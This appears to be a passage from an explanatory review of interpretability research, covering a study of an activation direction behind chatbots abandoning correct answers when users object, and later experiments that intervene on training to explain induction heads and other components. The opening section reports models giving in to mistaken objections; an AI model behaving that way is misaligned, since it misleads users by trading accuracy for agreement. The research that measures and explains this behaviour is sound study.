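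For each question on which a model sometimes gave in and sometimes held firm, the researchers subtracted its average activations when it held firm from those when it gave in. They averaged these differences across questions to get one direction for each model. They then tested whether the direction could distinguish the two behaviors on questions they had left out, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. They had set a minimum of 0.70 in advance. None of the models below 7 billion parameters reached it, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.78, Qwen2.5-14B 0.72 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.71.

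They ablated the direction at every layer in three of the models and counted how often each model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

| Model | Score of its direction | Change in rate of giving in (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.78 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (negative control) | 0.63 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

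In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate of giving in fell from 17.8% to 13.0%. The direction therefore has a causal role in giving in, although nearly three-quarters of the behaviour remained. The direction in Llama-3.1-8B had also passed the test, but the result for that model rules out an effect this large.

The negative control was meant to show that ablating an arbitrary direction would not have the same effect. Aamir and Bin Adil describe its result as no effect, but the confidence interval includes a fall of 4.8 points. The two Qwen estimates differ by 2.7 points, well within their combined uncertainty. The control also used a different model. Removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would better test whether this particular direction matters.

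The direction may also partly reflect the wording of the objections. Each question came with each kind of objection only once, so whenever a model gave in on a question once and held firm another time, the objections were of different kinds. However, when Aamir and Bin Adil calculated a separate direction for each kind of objection, the directions were broadly similar, which suggests that wording is not the whole explanation.

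Aamir and Bin Adil do not test whether training rewarded the model for giving in, though they cite earlier work on this explanation. Many researchers suspect that training rewards chatbots in general for giving in, because raters may prefer answers that agree with them. All eight models in the study had already gone through instruction training, so it cannot show whether the direction existed before that stage.

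The paper's results suggest another possible training history. Objections led Qwen2.5-7B to the right answer in 19.4% of cases where its first answer was wrong, and to a wrong answer in 18.3% of cases where its first answer was right. Training may have rewarded the model for correcting real mistakes, and giving in when it was right may be a by-product, like an induction head's mistake about "Mrs Potter". The habit might also come from pretraining, since people in ordinary text often back down when challenged.

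Researchers could help decide between these histories by looking for the direction in the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and ablating it there. They could also check whether the ratings used in later training favoured answers that gave in over answers that correctly held firm, much as OpenAI compared answers with and without goblins. With records of the training updates, they could identify which examples strengthened the weights that write to this direction.

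The most direct test would repeat the later training twice from the same base model, once without the examples that reward agreeing with a mistaken user and once without those that reward accepting a valid correction. If only the first change made the direction lose its effect, that would be good evidence that training had rewarded giving in. If only the second did, giving in would probably be a by-product of learning to accept corrections. If neither change alone made much difference, researchers would have to leave out both sets of examples before ruling out either explanation.

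## Experiments that intervene on training

The tawny-flanked prinia, a small African bird, lays eggs with markings so distinctive that each female can recognise her own. The evidence now favours the view that the markings help the bird spot eggs that a cuckoo finch has laid in its nest, although *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* relates that European naturalists first took them for camouflage. Some of this evidence comes from nesting birds that have spread to islands without such parasites, where their eggs lose the markings over generations.

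Researchers control what a neural network trains on, so they can experiment on the training itself. In a training-time intervention, they change the data, the loss or the activations while the network learns, then compare the result with an unchanged run.

| Experiment | What researchers do | What they hope to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stop a component from forming or working during training | Whether the network needs the component to learn an ability |
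| Removing pressure | Take away the part of the loss that seems to favour the component | Whether the component forms without that pressure |
| Regrowth | Remove a component from a trained network and resume training | Whether training still favours the component |

Removing the training pressure thought to have favored a component is the most direct test of what the component was trained for. Blocking a component during training shows what it contributed to later learning, which may not be what it was trained for. For example, a network might need an attention head to learn grammar even if training had produced that head for something else. Removing a component and continuing training to see whether it grows back tests the pressure at the time of removal, so the result is mainly evidence about recent selection, which Godfrey-Smith uses to define function.

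### Blocking heads while a network learns

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, introduced a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replace certain activations with values they choose, while the gradient updates the rest of the network. The idea comes from neuroscientists' use of light to control neurons in living animals.

In one experiment, small networks were trained on a matching task. Each sequence shows two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then repeats one of the characters. The network has to give that character's label. The labels change at random between sequences, so the network has to look them up rather than memorise them. For a long time it only guessed between the two labels in the sequence. Then induction heads formed in its second layer, and its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99%.

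Singh and colleagues ablated the second layer's eight heads one at a time in the finished network. Only the loss of Head 3, the strongest, made a noticeable difference, and it lowered performance by about 1 percentage point. But when they kept a single head and removed the other seven, Head 3 achieved about 98% by itself, and some of the others also did well.

They then trained the network again from the same starting weights, once for each of the eight heads, with the other seven switched off throughout. Each network eventually did as well on the training task as the full network, but the sudden improvement came later. Any one of the eight heads is therefore enough for the network to learn the task. The extra heads seem to make learning faster, which no ablation of the finished network could have shown.

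These runs don't explain why each head formed in the full network. Head 3 learned fastest on its own and was also the first to form when all eight heads were available, which is consistent with the heads competing to reduce the same error. But Head 1, the second to form in the full network, was the third slowest on its own. Singh and colleagues suggest that Head 3's presence may have helped Head 1 form.

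They also clamped parts of the induction mechanism to find out why it forms so suddenly. A simplified version of their explanation uses three numbers, a, b and c. The network's output is their product, the target is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. The gradient for a is then

gradient for a = −(1 − abc) × bc

If all three start at 0.1, this is about −0.01. If we clamp b and c at 1, it is −0.9, 90 times as strong. So each number grows very slowly until the others have grown, and then all three rise together.

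Singh and colleagues identified three parts of the induction mechanism: the earlier head's record of the previous token, the matching of query to key, and the copying of the label. The sudden improvement normally came after about 200,000 training steps, but it came after about 75,000 when they supplied the record of the previous token ready-made. When only copying was left to learn, the loss fell smoothly from the start. Adding characters to the task slowed the learning of matching, and adding labels slowed the learning of copying.

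The training pressure on one part of a mechanism therefore depends on the state of the other parts. A record of the previous token can't improve this kind of prediction until something later in the network uses it. So the earlier head may have been trained for an effect that it can have only with the help of another head.

### Penalising a property

Researchers can also add a term to the loss that discourages a property wherever it appears. Chen and colleagues did this with BERT's grammatical attention, the tendency of some heads to attend to grammatically related words. Their training loss was

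ordinary loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive λ discourages this attention and a negative λ encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 training steps. Guessing would score 0.50 on the grammar test.

| Grammatical attention | Ordinary loss | Accuracy on grammar |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
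| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Discouraged for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Discouraging the attention throughout training made the models worse at grammar. This is stronger evidence that the attention matters than the earlier ablations provide, because the models had all of training to learn another method and still did not fully compensate. Chen and colleagues conclude that some grammatical abilities depend on this attention. However, the penalty also makes it harder for the models to use related words for any other purpose. A verb and its object help to predict each other's meaning as well as their grammar, and the higher loss suggests that the damage went beyond grammar.

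The penalty's effect also depended on timing. A brief penalty at the start did no harm and may have helped slightly, although the advantage faded in longer runs. If the penalty lasted much longer, the models never developed the usual burst of grammatical attention after it ended. They seemed to have learned another strategy instead, which began to reduce the loss at around step 6,000. Results were worst when the penalty was lifted while that strategy was forming.

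A penalty of this kind opposes, but doesn't remove, the pressure that normally produces grammatical attention. The experiment therefore shows what the attention contributes to learning, but not which examples made it form.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, used a similar penalty on networks that classify images. Many neurons in such networks respond mostly to one class, such as dogs. Leavitt and Morcos measured a neuron's selectivity as

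(average response to its favourite class − average response to the others) / (sum of the two averages)

The class selectivity index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to only one. Earlier researchers had ablated selective neurons in trained networks and reached conflicting conclusions about their importance, so Leavitt and Morcos asked whether a network needs to learn selectivity at all.

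Across 20 runs for each setting, reducing the neurons' selectivity mostly did not harm accuracy. In one network, reducing average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not affect accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only about 2 percentage points. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2 points. A further check showed that the result could not be explained by the network spreading its selectivity across combinations of neurons.

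*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports a different result. In its experiments, selectivity normally peaked in the first few epochs (passes through the training data). Strongly penalizing selectivity from the start prevented this peak and lowered accuracy throughout training. The two studies used different networks and penalties, and a strong enough penalty may disrupt learning for reasons unrelated to selectivity.

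Selective neurons are not necessarily by-products just because a network can do without them. Training may have produced them because they lowered the loss, although another solution would have worked equally well. Similarly, a mouse can form muscle without MyoD, but that doesn't mean MyoD has no function.

### Training without the reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, came closest to removing the training pressure that favors induction heads. They trained two one-billion-parameter language models from the same random seed and on the same text. The standard model learned from every token, while the other model's loss left out every token that an induction head could have predicted. They call this method HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text.

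The rule is to leave out a token if the same pair, made up of that token and the one before it, has already occurred in the passage. In "the cat saw the cat", the second "cat" does not count, because "the cat" has appeared before. The second "the" does count, because "saw the" is new. The model still reads the tokens that don't count, and the loss is the average over the rest:

HAPAX loss = −(1 / number of tokens that count) × Σ ln(probability of each token that counts)

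The rule excluded 13.2 billion of the 41.7 billion training tokens, or 31.7%. Training on fewer tokens might itself reduce copying, so Şahin and colleagues trained a third model for 5,000 steps, leaving out the same number of tokens from each passage at random. They then tested how well each model could repeat a string of random tokens.

| Model after 5,000 steps | Accuracy at repeating random tokens | Loss on ordinary text |
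|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.7% | 2.67 |
| Random tokens left out | 93.5% | 2.70 |
| HAPAX | 13.3% | 3.76 |

Leaving out a third of the tokens therefore made little difference unless they were the ones that copying could predict. In the standard model, 12 of the 128 heads at some point put more than 80% of their attention on the token an induction head should attend to. In the HAPAX model, only one head did, and it developed gradually.

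This is strong evidence that training produces induction heads because copying helps predict repeated text. That explanation was already likely, but the earlier evidence for it was that predictions improve as the heads form.

However, HAPAX also discourages copying, in addition to removing the reward for it. Suppose "the" has occurred once, followed by "cat", and now occurs again. The next token counts toward the loss unless it is "cat", so copying would be wrong every time the prediction counts. This seems to have affected the HAPAX model, which got worse at repeating natural text as training went on. Of its ten heads with the strongest matching, six made the correct token less likely in the repetition test, compared with two in the standard model.

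A more neutral experiment would leave out every token that follows a repeated token, whether or not copying would have predicted it. This would discard much more of the text, but might show how many induction heads form when copying is neither rewarded nor penalised.

Some weak matching may not need any reward. Şahin and colleagues took an early layer's output from the standard model at step 5,000, when that output contained information about previous tokens, and inserted it into the same model with its original random weights. The highest matching score among the heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The heads that responded most also ranked among the strongest matchers at the end of training. Two of the three strongest matchers in the HAPAX model also responded to this test.

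Chance at the start of training may therefore influence which heads later become induction heads, and may also explain some of the matching that survived in the HAPAX model. Heads that record the previous token have other uses, such as recognising words made of several tokens, and later heads may match on that information without being trained to. So weak matching in a finished model is poor evidence that training favoured matching.

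### Tracing the pressure to training examples

HAPAX removes a whole category of tokens. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for the particular passages that help a head to form. For each training passage z, they estimated

influence of z = −(gradient of z's loss)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × (gradient of the head's score)

Both gradients are with respect to the head's weights. The head's score measures how well it performs its task, such as matching prefixes. H describes how sharply the loss curves as the weights change, and multiplying by its inverse estimates how far the weights would move if the passage counted slightly more in training. A positive influence means the passage strengthens the head.

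For a single weight, suppose the passage's gradient is 6, the curvature is 2, and raising the weight lowers the head's score at a rate of 0.1. The influence is −6 × ½ × (−0.1) = 0.3. It is positive because the passage lowers the weight, and a lower weight makes the head better at matching.

These are only estimates, so Chen, Luo and Pan tested them by retraining four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, concentrating on the period when induction heads form. Removing the most influential passages, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads. Duplicating those passages made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating the same number of random passages had little effect.

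Many of the influential passages were highly repetitive, such as computer code, mathematical markup and database records. One contained only "Aczg", repeated many times. This example helps with the earlier problem of whether a head was trained to promote repeated words or repeated names. A meaningless string contains no names, so its influence must come from repetition of some kind. The researchers also generated artificial passages with the same patterns, and adding these raised the induction scores of all four models by about 10% to 16%.

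Yet the heads eventually reached similar strength whether the researchers removed the influential passages, duplicated them or left them alone. The heads also continued to develop when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the passages during the critical period. Repetition is so common in text that no small set of passages is essential for the heads to develop. This is compatible with the HAPAX result, because HAPAX removed the reward for nearly all exact repetition, while the deletions removed only the most repetitive passages.

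Influential passages were also spread evenly through training, so a run of repetitive text did not cause the sudden appearance of induction heads. This fits Singh and colleagues' account, in which steady pressure has little visible effect until several parts of the mechanism have developed.

The formula is incomplete for the same reason. It counts only a passage's direct influence on the head's own weights. A passage that strengthens the earlier head also makes the induction head more useful, but the induction head's influence scores omit this effect.

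Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, instead changed the weight of individual tokens in the loss. They estimated how each head in a 3-million-parameter language model would respond if a given token counted slightly more, and used these estimates to pick out tokens linked to the induction mechanism. They then trained new models in which these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual, with four runs for each setting.

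With a weight of zero, induction heads hardly formed. With weights of two and four, they formed sooner and matched more strongly. Ordinary models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had three. Because the strength of the heads rose and fell with the weight, this evidence is more convincing than a single on/off comparison. It also suggests that the HAPAX result was not due only to its pressure against copying.

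More pressure does not always make a component more important to the finished network. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed copying exercises into the training text of models with up to a billion parameters. Each exercise was a string of 20 random tokens followed by the same string. The exercises made induction heads more active, but ablating the strongest induction heads did the most damage, relative to the model's performance, in models trained only on natural text. Sabry and Belz think the exercises spread copying over more heads, so each head mattered less.

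The size of an ablation effect can be a poor measure of how strongly training favoured a component. In this experiment, ablating the best copying heads did less damage to the models with more training pressure to copy. Sabry and Belz also trained models on exercises in which the second string was reversed. These models hardly developed heads for copying backwards, so rewarding an effect does not guarantee that training will produce the component researchers expect.

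### When two methods fit the data equally well

In Wang and Murfet's other experiment, a network learns to judge whether a string of brackets is correctly formed, as "(())" is. It can learn to check that every bracket closes properly, or to check only that there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. Strings such as "))((" would distinguish the two methods, but the training data contained none, so both methods gave the right answer to every training example.

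Wang and Murfet measured how often each network rejected strings like "))((" after training. A network that checks the nesting should score close to 1, and one that only counts should score close to 0. On the original data, the average was 0.31 and most networks counted. They then added strings that checking the nesting and counting both correctly reject. When the added strings were nearly well nested but had two extra closing brackets, all 100 new networks learned to count, and the average fell to 0.004. Adding a different kind of string, with nearly equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, raised the average to 0.50.

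The reduction in loss can't explain why a network learned one method rather than the other, since either would have reduced it to zero. Wang and Murfet propose that training favours solutions whose weights can vary more without increasing the loss, and that the added strings changed how much each solution's weights could vary. This explanation is not yet secure, because they designed the second kind of string to make counting less favourable, but their measurements suggested that it made nesting more favourable instead.

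Training may well have shaped the parts of a counting network to count, because counting lowered the loss. But this doesn't explain why the network doesn't check the nesting. Someone who wants to predict how the next network will behave may need both explanations.

### Do induction heads underlie in-context learning?

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be the main source of in-context learning in large models. Later researchers have disagreed about this, partly because some measure how much better a model predicts late tokens than early ones, while others measure few-shot accuracy, which is how well it does a task after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

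Olsson and colleagues used the first measure. Besides ablating heads, they tried an early training-time intervention, changing the architecture so that a head's key at each position could include information from the previous token. This makes induction possible without a second head. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, one-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the sudden improvement came earlier. This is good evidence that the ability to match and copy causes the improvement in later predictions.

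Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, measured few-shot accuracy after ablating a small share of induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract patterns fell by up to about 32%, to nearly the level of guessing, and the models benefited much less from examples in language tasks.

| Study | What the researchers changed | Measure | Result |
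|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | Ablated heads in small finished models | Later versus earlier tokens | Induction heads account for most of the improvement |
| Crosbie and Shutova | Ablated induction heads in two large finished models | Few-shot performance | Large fall |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Ablated induction heads but spared function-vector heads | Both | Little effect on few-shot accuracy in larger models, more on later tokens |
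| Chen, Luo and Pan | Removed or duplicated influential passages | Later versus earlier tokens | Improvement weakens or strengthens with the heads |
| Sabry and Belz | Added copying exercises | Few-shot accuracy | No consistent gain |
| Şahin and colleagues | Left copyable tokens out of the loss | Both | Later tokens improve less, but accuracy on tasks with new answers is similar |

Most of the conflict disappears once we separate the two measures. Crosbie and Shutova still conflict with Yin and Steinhardt, since both pairs ablated finished models and measured few-shot performance. Yin and Steinhardt offer an explanation. Function-vector heads, which represent the task that the examples show, typically have higher induction scores than 90% to 95% of all heads, so ablating the heads with the highest induction scores may also remove some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt did not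 control for this overlap, they also found that ablating induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy.

Chen, Luo and Pan present their result as direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, which they measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the average over the first 50. Şahin and colleagues argue, however, that this kind of score mostly measures copying. In their standard model, the score improved suddenly when induction heads formed. When they calculated it using only tokens that copying could not predict, the sudden improvement disappeared, and the standard model did no better than the HAPAX model. So Chen, Luo and Pan's experiment shows that induction heads help a model benefit from repetition, but not that they help it learn a new task.

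For new tasks, the best evidence comes from 34 tasks used by Şahin and colleagues. The model has to produce the answers rather than find them in the question, such as giving the capital of Egypt after seeing other countries and their capitals. The standard model averaged 20.6% and the HAPAX model 19.5%. But some of these tasks have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues chose examples with other answers, the standard model fell to 15.1% and the HAPAX model rose to 22.1%.

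The second comparison gives HAPAX an unfair advantage. If the only possible answers in it are "positive" and "negative", and every example is "negative", the right answer must be "positive". A model biased against repetition could therefore do well without understanding the task. On this kind of sentiment task, the HAPAX model scored 36.8% and the standard model 2.7%. With ordinary examples, the HAPAX model scored 17.4% and the standard model 64.6%.

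Tasks whose answers are unlikely to appear among the examples give a fairer comparison. On these, the HAPAX model was better than the standard model at turning the present tense into the past (78.2% against 55.3%) and singular nouns into plurals (76.6% against 63.9%). It was also slightly better at translation, though both models were poor at it. On tasks where the answer appears in the question, the HAPAX model was usually much worse. For example, it chose the first of three items correctly only 19.1% of the time, against 94.9% for the standard model.

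Strong induction heads therefore don't seem to be necessary for learning this kind of task from examples, at least in models of this size. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model and remained important for these tasks. This counts against Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to function vectors, or at least against the idea that induction is a necessary one. It doesn't show that the function-vector heads in ordinary models formed without help from induction. A network may be able to develop the same mechanism in more than one way, just as each of Singh and colleagues' eight heads could learn the matching task alone.

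### Removing a part and resuming training

If training still favours a component, it might grow back after researchers remove it. Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested something close to this. They trained three small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in text. They then ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, set the weights of the top half to zero, and resumed training.

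In DistilBERT, removing neurons that responded to place names reduced the overall score for finding names from 0.937 to 0.034, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score recovered to 0.915 after two more passes through the training data and to 0.928 after eight. The response to place names returned in different neurons, often in earlier layers. The largest share of neurons that responded strongly to place names was in the last layer before the removal and in a middle layer afterwards. Many of the neurons that took over had already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Egyptian" and "Bronze" later also responded to "Damascus" and "Maltese".

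The recovery shows that training still favoured the ability to find names, as expected since that was the task, but not that it favoured the neurons Lo and colleagues removed. Once other neurons had learned to find names, less error remained for the original ones to correct.

The control experiment also raises doubts about how special those neurons were. In DistilGPT2, removing half the neurons at random reduced the score from 0.443 to 0.219, while removing the neurons most closely linked to place names reduced it only from 0.434 to 0.385. The model recovered from both. Lo and colleagues point out that it recovered more slowly after random removal, but random removal had also done more damage.

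A regrowth test of an attention head would need a different design. The gradient for each of a head's matrices W_O and W_V is proportional to the other matrix, so if researchers set both to zero, neither can change and the head can't regrow, however useful it might be. They would have to reset its weights to small random values instead.

Researchers could then resume training on the original data and compare the result with a run without the suspected selection pressure. For an induction head, the second run could leave repeated tokens out of the loss. If the head returned only in the first run, that would be good evidence that training still favoured copying there. If it returned in neither, other heads might have taken over before it could recover. To test that, the researchers could block the other heads from copying while training continued.

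### From a new run to the original one

A second training run produces a different network, so we need a reason to treat it as evidence about the first. The best designs start both runs from the same weights, use the same text in the same order, and change one thing. The second run then shows, as nearly as possible, what would have happened in the first if that one thing had been different. An experimenter could use this method to distinguish the two small networks that ended with the same weight but had learned it from different inputs.

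However, the effects of the change will spread to the rest of the network. The HAPAX model's loss on ordinary text was much higher than the standard model's, so the two may differ in many ways unrelated to copying. The control that omitted random tokens rules out a general shortage of training signal, but not every side effect specific to removing repeated text.

Another problem is the small number of training runs. Chen and colleagues' study of grammar used three for each setting, and Wang and Murfet's study of induction heads used four. Şahin and colleagues' main results come from one run of each kind, though two further pairs of runs on different hardware and a comparison of larger models showed similar trends. The margins of error reported in that study reflect the choice of test questions, not how much the results would vary between training runs.

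Cost limits all of these methods. Şahin and colleagues' largest models had 2.8 billion parameters. Chen, Luo and Pan traced influential passages for models with up to 7 billion, but found retraining those models too expensive. Developers of the largest models are unlikely to repeat an entire training run to learn about one head. They could save money by starting from a checkpoint shortly before the head forms and training only through the period of interest. A particular head would also be easier to follow this way, since the original and repeated runs would share most of their history.

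If induction heads form in the unchanged run but not when the loss excludes repeated tokens, the heads in the original run probably formed because the loss rewarded the prediction of repeated text. This conclusion is about induction heads in general, because a different head might have become one if the starting weights had been different. Further experiments that vary the kind of repetition would be needed to test whether the heads were trained for some narrower effect within repeated text.

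A negative result is harder to interpret. Induction heads still formed when Chen, Luo and Pan removed the most influential passages from the training data, even though those passages had helped the heads form. The remaining text contained enough repetition to produce them, but more slowly.

We can't tell from these experiments what keeps induction heads in place once they exist. To find out, researchers could train a model normally until the heads have formed, then stop counting repeated tokens in the loss and see whether the heads fade, as egg markings did in birds that reached islands without cuckoos. They would also need to avoid the pressure against copying that HAPAX creates, which might itself make the heads disappear.
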